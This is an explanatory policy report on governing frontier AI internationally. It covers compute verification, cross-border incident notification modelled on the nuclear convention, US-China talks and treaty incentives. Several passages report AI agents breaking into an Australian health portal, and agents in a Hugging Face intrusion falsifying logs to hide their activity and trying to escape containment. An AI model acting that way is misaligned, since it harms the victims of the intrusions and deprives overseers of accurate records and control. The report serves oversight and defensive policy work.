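Inspectors can look for undeclared jobs at a declared data centre by comparing the computing its chips could provide with the computing that verified jobs used, much as the IAEA compares totals for uranium. Suppose a centre has 10,000 H100 chips, which provide 300,000 chip-days of computing in a 30-day month. If verified jobs account for 97% of this, 9,000 chip-days remain unexplained. MIRI's training limit equals about 11,700 chip-days, so the unexplained computing from one month is too little for a forbidden run, but two months' worth is enough.

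Some gaps between expected and recorded computation will have innocent causes. Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and give an example in which a run takes 50% more operations than its declared size suggests. Inspectors would have to distinguish this extra computation from a secret job. They would also learn nothing from the totals about a data centre that the state never declared.

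### Security features in hardware

A chip could also help to verify its own work. A feature called secure boot ensures that the chip's basic software is approved, and that software could sign a record of each job. Another, confidential computing, lets one party test another's model without seeing the model or revealing the test. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools.

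Current chip security technologies may not withstand a government that has the chips in its own buildings. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security technologies made by Intel and its rival AMD. Manufacturers often cannot repair a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Scher and Thiergart think a secure processor in a tamper-proof case, attached to existing chips, could be ready sooner. A version that only confirms a chip's location might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install. More flexible versions could also check what the chip is doing, or make it stop unless an international body renews its licence.

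Whoever issues a licence of this kind could switch off another country's AI. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any shutdown. This decision is not urgent, because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still places hardware off-switches, on-chip meters and proofs of how a model was trained in the research stage. It identifies these three as the mechanisms an international treaty would need most.

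### Staff interviews and national intelligence

Large AI projects are hard to keep secret partly because they involve so many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Inspectors could interview staff separately and compare their answers. A treaty could also offer whistleblowers anonymity, rewards or asylum, and give employees regular meetings with inspectors so that employers could not easily stop them from reporting.

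These methods need no new technology, and an agreed list of questions would limit the information they expose. It is less clear how well they would work, because a state could confine a secret project to a few loyal people, and AI systems may reduce the number of engineers the project needs. Interviews are still useful alongside technical checks, because anyone who tampers with a sensor or falsifies a log may need help from colleagues.

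Intelligence agencies can monitor another state without its consent, using satellites, financial records, intercepted messages and human sources. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But an agency may refuse to reveal how it obtained its evidence, which makes the evidence hard for other states to check. Countries with weak agencies would have to rely on stronger ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that these countries might trust the United States and China to watch each other, since each has a strong interest in catching the other's violations. That would not help if both powers decided to ignore the agreement.

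### What inspectors could still miss

As dangerous AI comes to require less computing, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared sites to fail before the other parts of verification. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, employ fewer people and leave fewer public records. Yet 10,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's training limit in little more than a day.

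Baker and colleagues designed their methods for larger violations, those that use thousands of chips over several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for 60 days would provide 120,000 chip-days, about ten times MIRI's limit. Drafters who choose a limit as low as MIRI's would therefore need more precision than the six layers aim to provide. A higher limit would be easier to verify but would allow more dangerous models.

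Developers may also learn to spread training over many small sites. Satellites and visits to large data centres would then be less useful, while chip tracking and whistleblowers could still help. Because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, Baker and colleagues doubt that any system could enforce a fixed limit indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced models and give governments time to prepare defences before similar abilities spread.

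Rules on how people use a finished model are even harder to verify, because running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model. Inspectors would need to know where every copy is and what it does, and a small operation's power use could fall within a sensor's margin of error. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising approach is to keep the model's weights inside a few guarded data centres and monitor those closely. This is no longer possible once a company has published the weights.

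### Whether imperfect verification is enough

A treaty can work even if inspectors would miss some violations, because the risk of being caught may be enough to deter a state from cheating. Paul Nitze, an American arms control negotiator, argued in the 1980s that verification was good enough if it revealed any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond.

Nuclear safeguards have never offered certainty either. The IAEA applied them in 190 states in 2024, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) reports that, at the end of 2022, the agency had concluded for only 74 countries that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It can reach that conclusion only where an Additional Protocol is in place, so it did not necessarily suspect the rest. Still, states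 have kept the Non-Proliferation Treaty going for decades without full assurance of one another's compliance.

Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. If three checks each have a 50% chance of catching the same violation, and they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5^3, or 87.5%. But the checks may not be independent, because a security service that can silence whistleblowers can probably also coach the people inspectors interview.

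The weak point in the argument is how much a state might gain by cheating. If inspectors catch cheating with probability d, a state that cares only about the expected result will cheat when its gain from success is more than d ÷ (1 − d) times its loss from getting caught. At 87% detection, the gain would have to be nearly 7 times the loss, and at 95%, 19 times.

For most weapons, a ratio of 19 would be a strong deterrent. A government that expects superintelligence to give it permanent dominance over its rivals might think the gain is larger than that. It might also finish building it before anyone could respond, and verification would then fail Nitze's test even if inspectors eventually discovered the violation. A government that expects to lose control of superintelligence has much less to gain by building it in secret, so the same inspections could be enough to hold it to the agreement.

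## Reporting serious incidents across borders

Accidents need a different arrangement from inspections, which look for violations that a government wants to hide. The government of the country where an accident starts may be willing to warn others but not yet know about it. If an AI agent breaks into a foreign computer system without being instructed to, the system's owner can limit the damage only if someone notices the break-in and warns them in time.

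### The nuclear precedent

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not announce the accident for more than two days. By then, workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the IAEA's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986). It came into force that October and now has 136 parties, including a few international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

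The duty to notify begins when three conditions hold. An accident must involve a listed kind of facility or activity, such as a reactor or the transport of nuclear fuel, under a state's jurisdiction. It must have released radioactive material or be likely to. And the material must have crossed a border, or might do so, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The state where the accident happened must then do the following:

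1. It notifies the states that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and gives the accident's nature, time and location.
2. It promptly sends what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and any protective measures, and updates this as the emergency develops.
3. It answers affected states' requests for more information, as far as is reasonably practicable.

Every party must also have a contact point available at all times. The IAEA keeps the list of contacts and forwards notices to other states. Recipients may use the information freely unless the sender provided it in confidence.

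The convention sets no deadline in hours. It also sets no radiation level above which states must report an accident, so each state judges for itself whether an accident is significant. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that probably came from Russia, but no state admitted to an accident. The amounts were too small to endanger people in the rest of Europe, so a state could argue that it had no duty to report the release.

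A country that doesn't report a large nuclear accident risks being found out, because other countries can detect the radiation. But the victim of a break-in by an AI agent may not notice it. An AI convention would therefore depend more on what companies find and report than a nuclear one does.

### What an AI notification system needs

- **A duty to report at home.** Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that the United States and China would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. Some rules exist already. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, and the EU's code of practice gives them five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But these reports go to Californian or European authorities, who may have no duty to warn another country.
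- **A threshold for telling other states.** The nuclear trigger could be adapted to cover an AI system that a company under the state's jurisdiction built or runs, that has got outside its operators' limits, and that has affected another country or might do so. The words "might do so" matter, because a warning is most useful before the harm.
- **A contact point with technical staff.** A diplomat on night duty may not know which servers to disconnect. Triolo suggests that the staff could work in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies.
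- **A deadline.** If the clock starts only when a company is certain of what happened, the company can investigate for weeks. It could start instead when the company has good reason to suspect an incident. Early notices will sometimes be wrong, so senders need to be able to correct them without a penalty.
- **Protection of sensitive details.** A notice about an unrepaired software flaw could show a rival how to exploit it elsewhere. The first message could contain only what the victim needs, such as the time of the break-in, the system affected and the traces to look for. Triolo thinks the survival of a US-China channel would depend on how well it protects such information.

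### The Australian case

In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health data connected with Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent apparently gained access in June. OpenAI discovered the breach in August, and the government received notice on 10 September.

| Event | Date | Time since the previous event | Rule that would have shortened the gap |
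|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gains access | June 2026 | | |
| OpenAI discovers it | August 2026 | 32 to 91 days | A duty to record agents' outside connections and review them regularly |
| Australia receives notice | 10 September 2026 | 10 to 40 days | A deadline that runs from discovery |

A reporting deadline alone would not have shortened the first gap, which was probably the longer one. If OpenAI had also reviewed its records every week and had three days to report a suspected break-in, Australia would have known within about ten days instead of 72 to 101, provided the records revealed the access.

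Passing notices between governments could also cause delays. Under the nuclear convention, a state warns other states. If an AI rule copied this, OpenAI would tell the US government, which would then tell the Australian government. Requiring the company to tell both at once would be faster and would prevent the US government from delaying the warning for political reasons. The channel between governments would still be useful when the company doesn't know whom to contact or the victim doesn't believe the message.

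According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models took part in the Hugging Face intrusion in July and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. For a reporting rule to work, companies therefore need to keep records where the agents cannot alter them.

The other problem is that the victim can know about an attack before the developer knows that its agents are responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July. If the reporting period had started when the developer learned of its agents' involvement, it would have started a week after the attack ended. Victims should therefore be able to report attacks too, and when they do, developers should have to check whether their own agents were involved.

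### Which incidents should trigger a notice

Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or infrastructure of similar importance, should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

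Applied to the cases of 2026, these tests give different results.

| Test | Australian portal | Hugging Face | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access in another country | Yes | Unclear, since both companies are American | Could produce many minor notices |
| Serious physical or economic harm | Probably not, unless someone misused the data | Unclear | The warning may come after the harm |
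| Danger to nuclear command or similar systems | No | No | Leaves almost every incident unreported |

States could use all three tests and send the reports under each to different people. Reports of unauthorised access would go to technical staff, reports of serious harm to ministers, and reports of a danger to nuclear systems to heads of government. Officials would then learn to use the channel on small incidents, and leaders would not have to deal with every report.

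Sisson also separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government will not report an attack that it ordered. It might report one by criminals on its territory, but police and cybersecurity agencies already exchange such warnings, so the clearer gap is in reporting accidents.

The researcher Christopher LaRoche worries that a government could mistake an accident for an attack. If AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he wrote, it is unclear how one side would assure the other that the intrusion was not deliberate. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him calling a hotline "a step in the right direction". But a government that had ordered an attack could use the hotline to call it an accident. A notice is more believable if it arrives before the victim has found the intrusion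 and includes evidence that the victim can check against its own records.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that before the September summit in Washington, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Treasury Secretary Bessent and China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a first round of AI talks that month, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

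The two governments then announced the results in almost the same words, quoted side by side in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both described a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They used different names for AI and gave slightly different timing for the next exchange, which the White House expected "by" November 2026 and China "in" November.

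Neither statement defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what notice each side would give the other. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would staff the line on each side. The statements also don't set a deadline for reporting, protect confidential details or specify a consequence for failing to report.

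Chinese negotiators appear to have noticed the same gaps. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a social media account linked to Chinese state television, says that the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. It lists what they would need to settle:

- what counts as a major risk or a severe loss of control;
- which incidents to report, and how quickly;
- what information to share;
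- what happens if one side does not report.

This agenda is sensible and overlaps a good deal with Triolo's recommendations. The last item will be the hardest, since neither government is likely to accept a penalty that the other controls.

On 10 November Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not announce a definition or a deadline.

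Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told NBC afterwards that both men wanted at least minimal safeguards but had not gone into definitions, as the Romanian article *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* reported.

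The most specific result Bessent described was an understanding that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would limit how armed forces use AI but does not cover accident reporting. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

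The exchange had not yet taken place, but United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it within their trade talks. In a Caixin article published on 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That discussion would cover the causes of incidents as well as the warnings, but it would also take the governments into domestic regulation, where they have more to disagree about.

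Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most US-China relations allow at present. By that standard, a list of contacts and a definition of a reportable incident would be a good outcome. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends that Washington and Beijing form a habit of talking before they need it. Regular test messages would be an easy way to begin.

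Even a well-designed channel can close when relations worsen. Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but then made limited use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Under the nuclear convention, a state that will not speak to its neighbour can send the notice through the IAEA instead, but the US-China arrangement has no second route.

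### A registry of incidents

On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI models with advanced cyber abilities. The body would also keep a registry of significant security incidents, which the scientists want to make public eventually. They also want developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight, according to Report, citing Reuters. They consider voluntary commitments insufficient and ask organisations to adopt strict containment immediately, while governments work on formal oversight.

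A hotline sends a warning within hours to the few people who can stop an incident, while a registry lets many people compare incidents over months and find shared causes. The registry can therefore wait to publish an incident until the victim has fixed the flaw, which makes publication safer. Companies may still leave out embarrassing cases. Aviation authorities reduce this problem by offering confidentiality and some protection from penalties to people who report their own mistakes, and an AI registry could do the same for incidents that companies report promptly.

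Some people see the incidents of 2026 as engineering failures, in which developers connected capable agents to badly isolated test systems. They want better isolation and monitoring rather than a new institution. The UN panel's first explanation of the Hugging Face intrusion supports this view, as does the scientists' emphasis on containment. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

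But engineers in other industries improve their designs partly by studying one another's failures, so this view supports creating a registry. It also does not address the panel's second explanation, that current training methods are to blame. A registry could help test the two explanations. If agents rarely try to get out once companies have isolated them properly, poor engineering was probably most of the problem. If they keep trying, developers' training methods are at least partly to blame. This test would require the registry to include failed attempts, which a rule limited to actual harm would miss.

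## Winning participation and enforcing the rules

A government gives up little by warning another about an escaped AI agent but much more by limiting its own developers, which it will hesitate to do unless it expects its rivals to do the same. Anyone designing an agreement therefore has to work out what each state would gain by joining and what it would gain by cheating.

### A two-state example

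Suppose two states each choose between restraining their AI developers and racing. The table uses invented numbers to show the value of each outcome to the state that is choosing.

| | The other state restrains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

If the other state holds back, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the other state races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Trust does not help, because a state certain that its rival would hold back would still race.

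Now suppose leaders fear that a state racing alone would lose control of its own AI, and this fear lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 2. If p is the probability that the other state shows restraint, the expected value of restraint is 3p, and the expected value of racing is 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better when 3p is greater than 1 + p, or when p is above 50%. Each state now prefers restraint if it thinks the other will show restraint too, so a credible promise from one can change what the other does.

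Fear of losing control can also make restraint harder. An AI that escapes in one country may harm the other, so a country that fears this may place a lower value on restraining alone. If that value falls from 0 to −1, p must be above two-thirds.

Verification also changes the choice. Suppose inspectors detect racing with probability d, early enough for the other state to resume its own programme. When they detect it, both states race and each gets 1. Let p be the probability that the other state shows restraint. If racing alone would have given a state 2, restraint is better when p is above (1 − d) ÷ 2. If it would have given 4, p must be above (1 − d) ÷ (2d).

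| Chance of detection in time | Trust needed if racing alone pays 4 | Trust needed if racing alone pays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No amount is enough | Over 50% |
| 25% | No amount is enough | Over 37.5% |
| 50% | Over 50% | Over 25% |
| 80% | Over 12.5% | Over 10% |

Inspections reduce both what a state gains by cheating and what an honest state loses when its rival cheats. The second benefit depends on the honest state being able to catch up. If it has dismantled its chips and dispersed its researchers, detection may come too late to help much.

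### What the example leaves out

The example's biggest omission is companies. It has a state decide whether to race, but most frontier developers are private firms. A firm's owners keep the profits from racing, while an accident harms everyone, so the firm may want to race when its government would prefer restraint. The firm can also lobby against the agreement or move work abroad. A government can therefore keep its promise only to the extent that it controls its own developers.

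According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the main problem is that politicians are losing control of the companies that make the technology, not of the technology itself. He argued that a global treaty would take years and the companies could carry on in the meantime. He wants the EU and the US to enforce existing European legislation and laws against computer intrusion, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. His argument is a good reason not to wait for a treaty, but European and American prosecutors have little power over developers in China, and a government that fears falling behind may not want to prosecute its own developers.

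The example also has only one round. When states choose repeatedly, each can threaten to race from then on if the other cheats. With the original numbers, this threat makes mutual restraint worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least one-third. Arms control has often relied on such threats. However, the threat would not deter a state that expects superintelligence to give it permanent dominance, because that state does not expect another round.

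Finally, the two states are identical in the example. In reality, freezing computing power at current levels would preserve the American lead, so China might value a freeze at much less than 3.

### Changing what states gain and lose

With the original numbers, any penalty greater than 1 for racing, or any reward greater than 1 for restraint, makes restraint a state's better choice, whatever the other state does. Other states have to provide the reward every year that it works, but they never have to impose a penalty that deters racing. Real agreements usually combine rewards and penalties.

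**Minimum participation.** A treaty can be written to take effect only once enough states have joined, so that no state has to restrain itself alone at the start. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, and it came into force on schedule. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by 44 named states. It opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have signed but not ratified it.

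Drafters of an AI treaty could have it take effect once it is ratified by countries with a set share of computing power, rather than by a set number of countries. Twenty ratifications by countries without large data centres would restrain almost nobody. But the United States has an estimated 75% of the computing power in large AI clusters, so it could block any treaty that required more than 25%. With a lower requirement, the treaty could take effect without the United States, but the countries that joined would be accepting limits while the leading developer had none.

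**Chip supply.** Countries that make advanced chips, or the machines that produce them, can withhold them from states that refuse to join. The United States has already used much of this leverage against China for its own purposes. According to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), the United States restricted Huawei in 2019 and sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. Nvidia reported that by the end of its 2026 financial year it was effectively shut out of China's data-centre computing market, and that its absence had helped competitors build their own customer and developer bases.

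Washington can hardly threaten to cut off chips it already withholds from China. It could offer to resume some sales in exchange for inspections, but this offer will lose value as Chinese chips improve. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, Huawei presented a system that links many chips to train large models. Chip supply also gives other countries some leverage over the United States, but mainly the few in its chip supply chain.

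**Market access.** *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies or models. A country would qualify if its own rules and regulators met the international standard. Participating countries would refuse imports that contain or depend on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also withhold chips from those jurisdictions. Exporters in an uncertified country would therefore have a reason to press their government to join.

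The Montreal Protocol did something similar by restricting trade in CFCs and other controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined. Uncertified AI would be harder to spot at a border than CFCs, and the country that loses access may retaliate. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory towards American technology companies. A large market such as the European Union might withstand such retaliation, but a small one probably could not. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a government could be certified while its armed forces trained any system they wanted.

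**Shared benefits.** China and India joined the Montreal Protocol only after its members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help developing countries pay to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. An AI agreement could offer chips, training, access to models, or help with testing. These benefits matter most to countries that cannot build frontier models, and are unlikely to persuade the United States or China, which would supply most of them.

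**Sanctions.** If a member breaks the rules, the others can respond in stages, by suspending its benefits, then its chip supplies, then its access to their markets. These penalties are realistic against most states, though even a weak state can sometimes endure them. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and has kept its weapons through two decades of UN sanctions. The Security Council could not impose sanctions on the United States or China, because each has a veto. If one of those two broke the rules, the main penalty would be that the other resumed racing, which would bring back the danger the agreement was meant to prevent.

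### Evidence on enforcement

Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) gathered 224 studies of treaties' effects for their systematic review in PNAS, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, and combined the results of the 82 higher-quality studies. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security mostly did not.

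For treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms were the only feature drafters could control that showed potential to make the treaties more effective. This supports linking AI rules to trade, as Trager and colleagues suggest, and counts against a convention that relies on members to report on themselves.

The review cannot show that adding sanctions to a weak treaty would make it work. States may accept strong enforcement mainly where they already intend to comply, in which case enforcement partly reflects their commitment rather than causing it. An average over so many treaties also hides successes such as the Montreal Protocol. Drafters who insist on penalties may drive away the states they most need to restrain.

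### The Finnish-Norwegian call

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Finland and Norway launched in September 2026, has none of these incentives or penalties. It asks companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by qualified outsiders with enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to expertise and trusted testing. It also asks UN members to explore creating an international institution.

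The text does not say who would make testing mandatory, or what would happen to a company that refused. It calls for an institution that can "enable" verification, which could mean no more than publishing methods for national inspectors to use.

The list published by the President of the Republic of Finland has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. Eight of the EU's 27 members are on the Finnish list, including Germany and Spain. The other countries include Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.

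The United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the call at its launch, so it began without any of the five permanent members of the Security Council. It remains open, so they can still sign. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* put France's absence in its headline, but France does not seem to oppose the idea. The Bulgarian site Taralej's *Макрон призова за международен контрол върху изкуствения интелект* reports that President Macron called for an international organisation to keep the most powerful models from being controlled by a few companies or states.

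France, Britain and Japan then signed the Paris Declaration in November. The official list from Government.nl has nine countries, including Britain and Japan, although Stanciuc counted only six and left out both. The declaration cites the Finnish-Norwegian call as groundwork but does not repeat its request for an institution. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incident reports would help and what it might cover. France, Britain and Japan therefore endorsed common testing methods and early warnings without committing to a new body.

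The companies that signed in Paris also agreed to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and the shutdown mechanisms they promised must cover training and internal use. This addresses part of the problem that the two-state example leaves out. However, a company whose government sets no standards has little to follow.

### The UN, the G7 or the G20

Stubb has said he would personally prefer a body within the UN, while Støre hoped the G7 and G20 would take up the idea. The choice of forum affects who takes part and who can block an agreement.

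| Forum | Members on the Finnish list | Main advantage | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN | 20 of 193 states | Every state has a voice, and a majority can create a body | It cannot bind states without a treaty or a Security Council decision |
| G7 | Canada and Germany | Few members, most of them allies with a part in the chip supply chain | China is not a member |
| G20 | Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye | The United States and China are both members | It works by consensus and has no permanent staff |

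The European Commission also signed, and the EU takes part in both the G7 and the G20.

The General Assembly can outvote the United States, as it did when it appointed the scientific panel. That is enough to create a panel or an advisory body, but it would not open an American laboratory to inspectors. The G7 could agree on standards more quickly, although a group of rich countries would struggle to persuade China that its rules were neutral.

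The country holding the G20 or G7 presidency also has a large influence on the group's agenda. The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026 and opposes new oversight bodies there. Britain takes over in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the presidency to broker a global AI agreement, according to Stanciuc. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that he also offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. The United States is next in line to chair the G7.

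For supporters of a new institution, the G20 is the best place to seek common testing standards in 2027, since both main AI powers will take part and the chair wants a deal. It is poorly suited to creating an inspectorate, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, has already stressed that states might oversee models in different ways. Meanwhile, a smaller group could write a treaty with stronger rules and leave it open for others to join.

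### The American and Chinese positions

The American government has consistently rejected global governance of AI, but it accepts international coordination when it can choose the partners and the terms. In September 2025, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. His speech there a year later, Trump's remarks at APEC and the vote against the UN panel followed the same policy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies and to persuade allies to match American export controls.

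The Trump administration has not rejected verification altogether. In the same week of September 2025, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, although the United States did not sign the declaration. The incident channel with China shows that the United States will make narrow agreements with its main rival. Proposals that address a specific danger and create no new agency have the best chance of American support.

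China supports international bodies and has founded one. It proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The signatories include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba, Venezuela and ten African countries.

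The agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, that will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and help keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua's account mentions no power to test models, inspect laboratories or limit training. On that description, WAICO would not restrain a Chinese or Russian developer, though it may help its members acquire AI and the skills to use it. American officials may also see it as a way for China to gain influence, which would make them even less willing to join a larger body that China supports.

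Xi Jinping, who opened the Shanghai conference the next day, presented the organisation as an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also called for AI to stay under human control. InfoCom reports that he objected to stretching the idea of national security in AI and to putting one country's security above that of others. That objection applies most obviously to American chip controls. If China wants those controls lifted, inspectors could ask for something in return.

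### States without frontier developers

A country gives up very little by accepting a limit on frontier training if none of its companies could reach that limit. Such a country is therefore easier to persuade to join than the United States or China, but its participation restrains fewer developers. Its membership can still matter, because a company that wants to avoid the rules may look for a country outside the agreement with cheap electricity and room for a data centre.

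These countries want a say in decisions that affect them and access to AI. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". The Finnish-Norwegian call promises to strengthen oversight without widening the gap between countries in how much they benefit from AI, but it doesn't specify who would pay for this. Xi made developing countries a more specific offer of 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, according to InfoCom.

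They also have an interest in compensation. The Paris Declaration, which Sierra Leone signed, recognises that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. A treaty could go further by requiring developers to carry insurance or pay into a fund for foreign victims.

Countries can support both a Western group and a Chinese one. Kazakhstan helped found WAICO in July and signed the Finnish-Norwegian call in September. A government in that position can ask both sides for training, computing power or a seat on the governing board in return for its support. But if the two sides set different standards, it may have to decide which to apply at home.

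### What the public wants

Leaders will find it easier to accept limits on their countries' companies if voters agree. *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, reports a survey of 45,135 adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China, conducted between June and August 2024. The results are preliminary and come from presentation slides.

Respondents saw pairs of proposed AI agreements and chose the one they preferred. The researchers randomly varied four features of each proposal:

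- the number of participating countries, from 40 to 160 out of 195;
- who led the drafting (the UN, the EU, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together);
- how states would enforce it (globally, among several countries, domestically or not at all);
- its subject, such as autonomous weapons, job losses, misinformation or the protection of users' data.

The features varied at random, so the researchers could compare how often people chose proposals with each one. If a feature made no difference, people would choose proposals with it half of the time.

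Broad participation had the strongest effect on people's choices. People in all six countries preferred the UN to lead and favoured agreements with some form of enforcement. Selection rates fell between roughly 40% and 55%, so individual features changed people's choices only slightly. Younger and more educated people were somewhat more supportive of global agreements.

Respondents most often named autonomous weapons and job losses as worries, yet they preferred agreements that protected users' data. Gallego and colleagues suggest that people may think international rules would work better for data. A government that asks voters only what they fear could therefore misjudge which agreement they want.

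The preference for the UN is awkward for Washington, but the experiment gives it little reason to change its policy. Respondents had to choose between two agreements, so their answers show which kind they prefer but not how much they would give up to get one. The proposals did not mention slower medical research, higher prices or the risk that a rival would cheat, and none covered limits on training or foreign inspection of laboratories. The survey also took place two years before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed opinions.

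Public support can make it politically safer for a government to negotiate and harder for it to abandon talks, but it does not guarantee ratification. In 1999 the US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty by 51 votes to 48, although polls showed that a large majority of Americans supported it. Treaties need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and few voters choose their senator because of arms control. Domestic opinion also has no influence over foreign governments, and voters cannot object to a training run kept secret from them.
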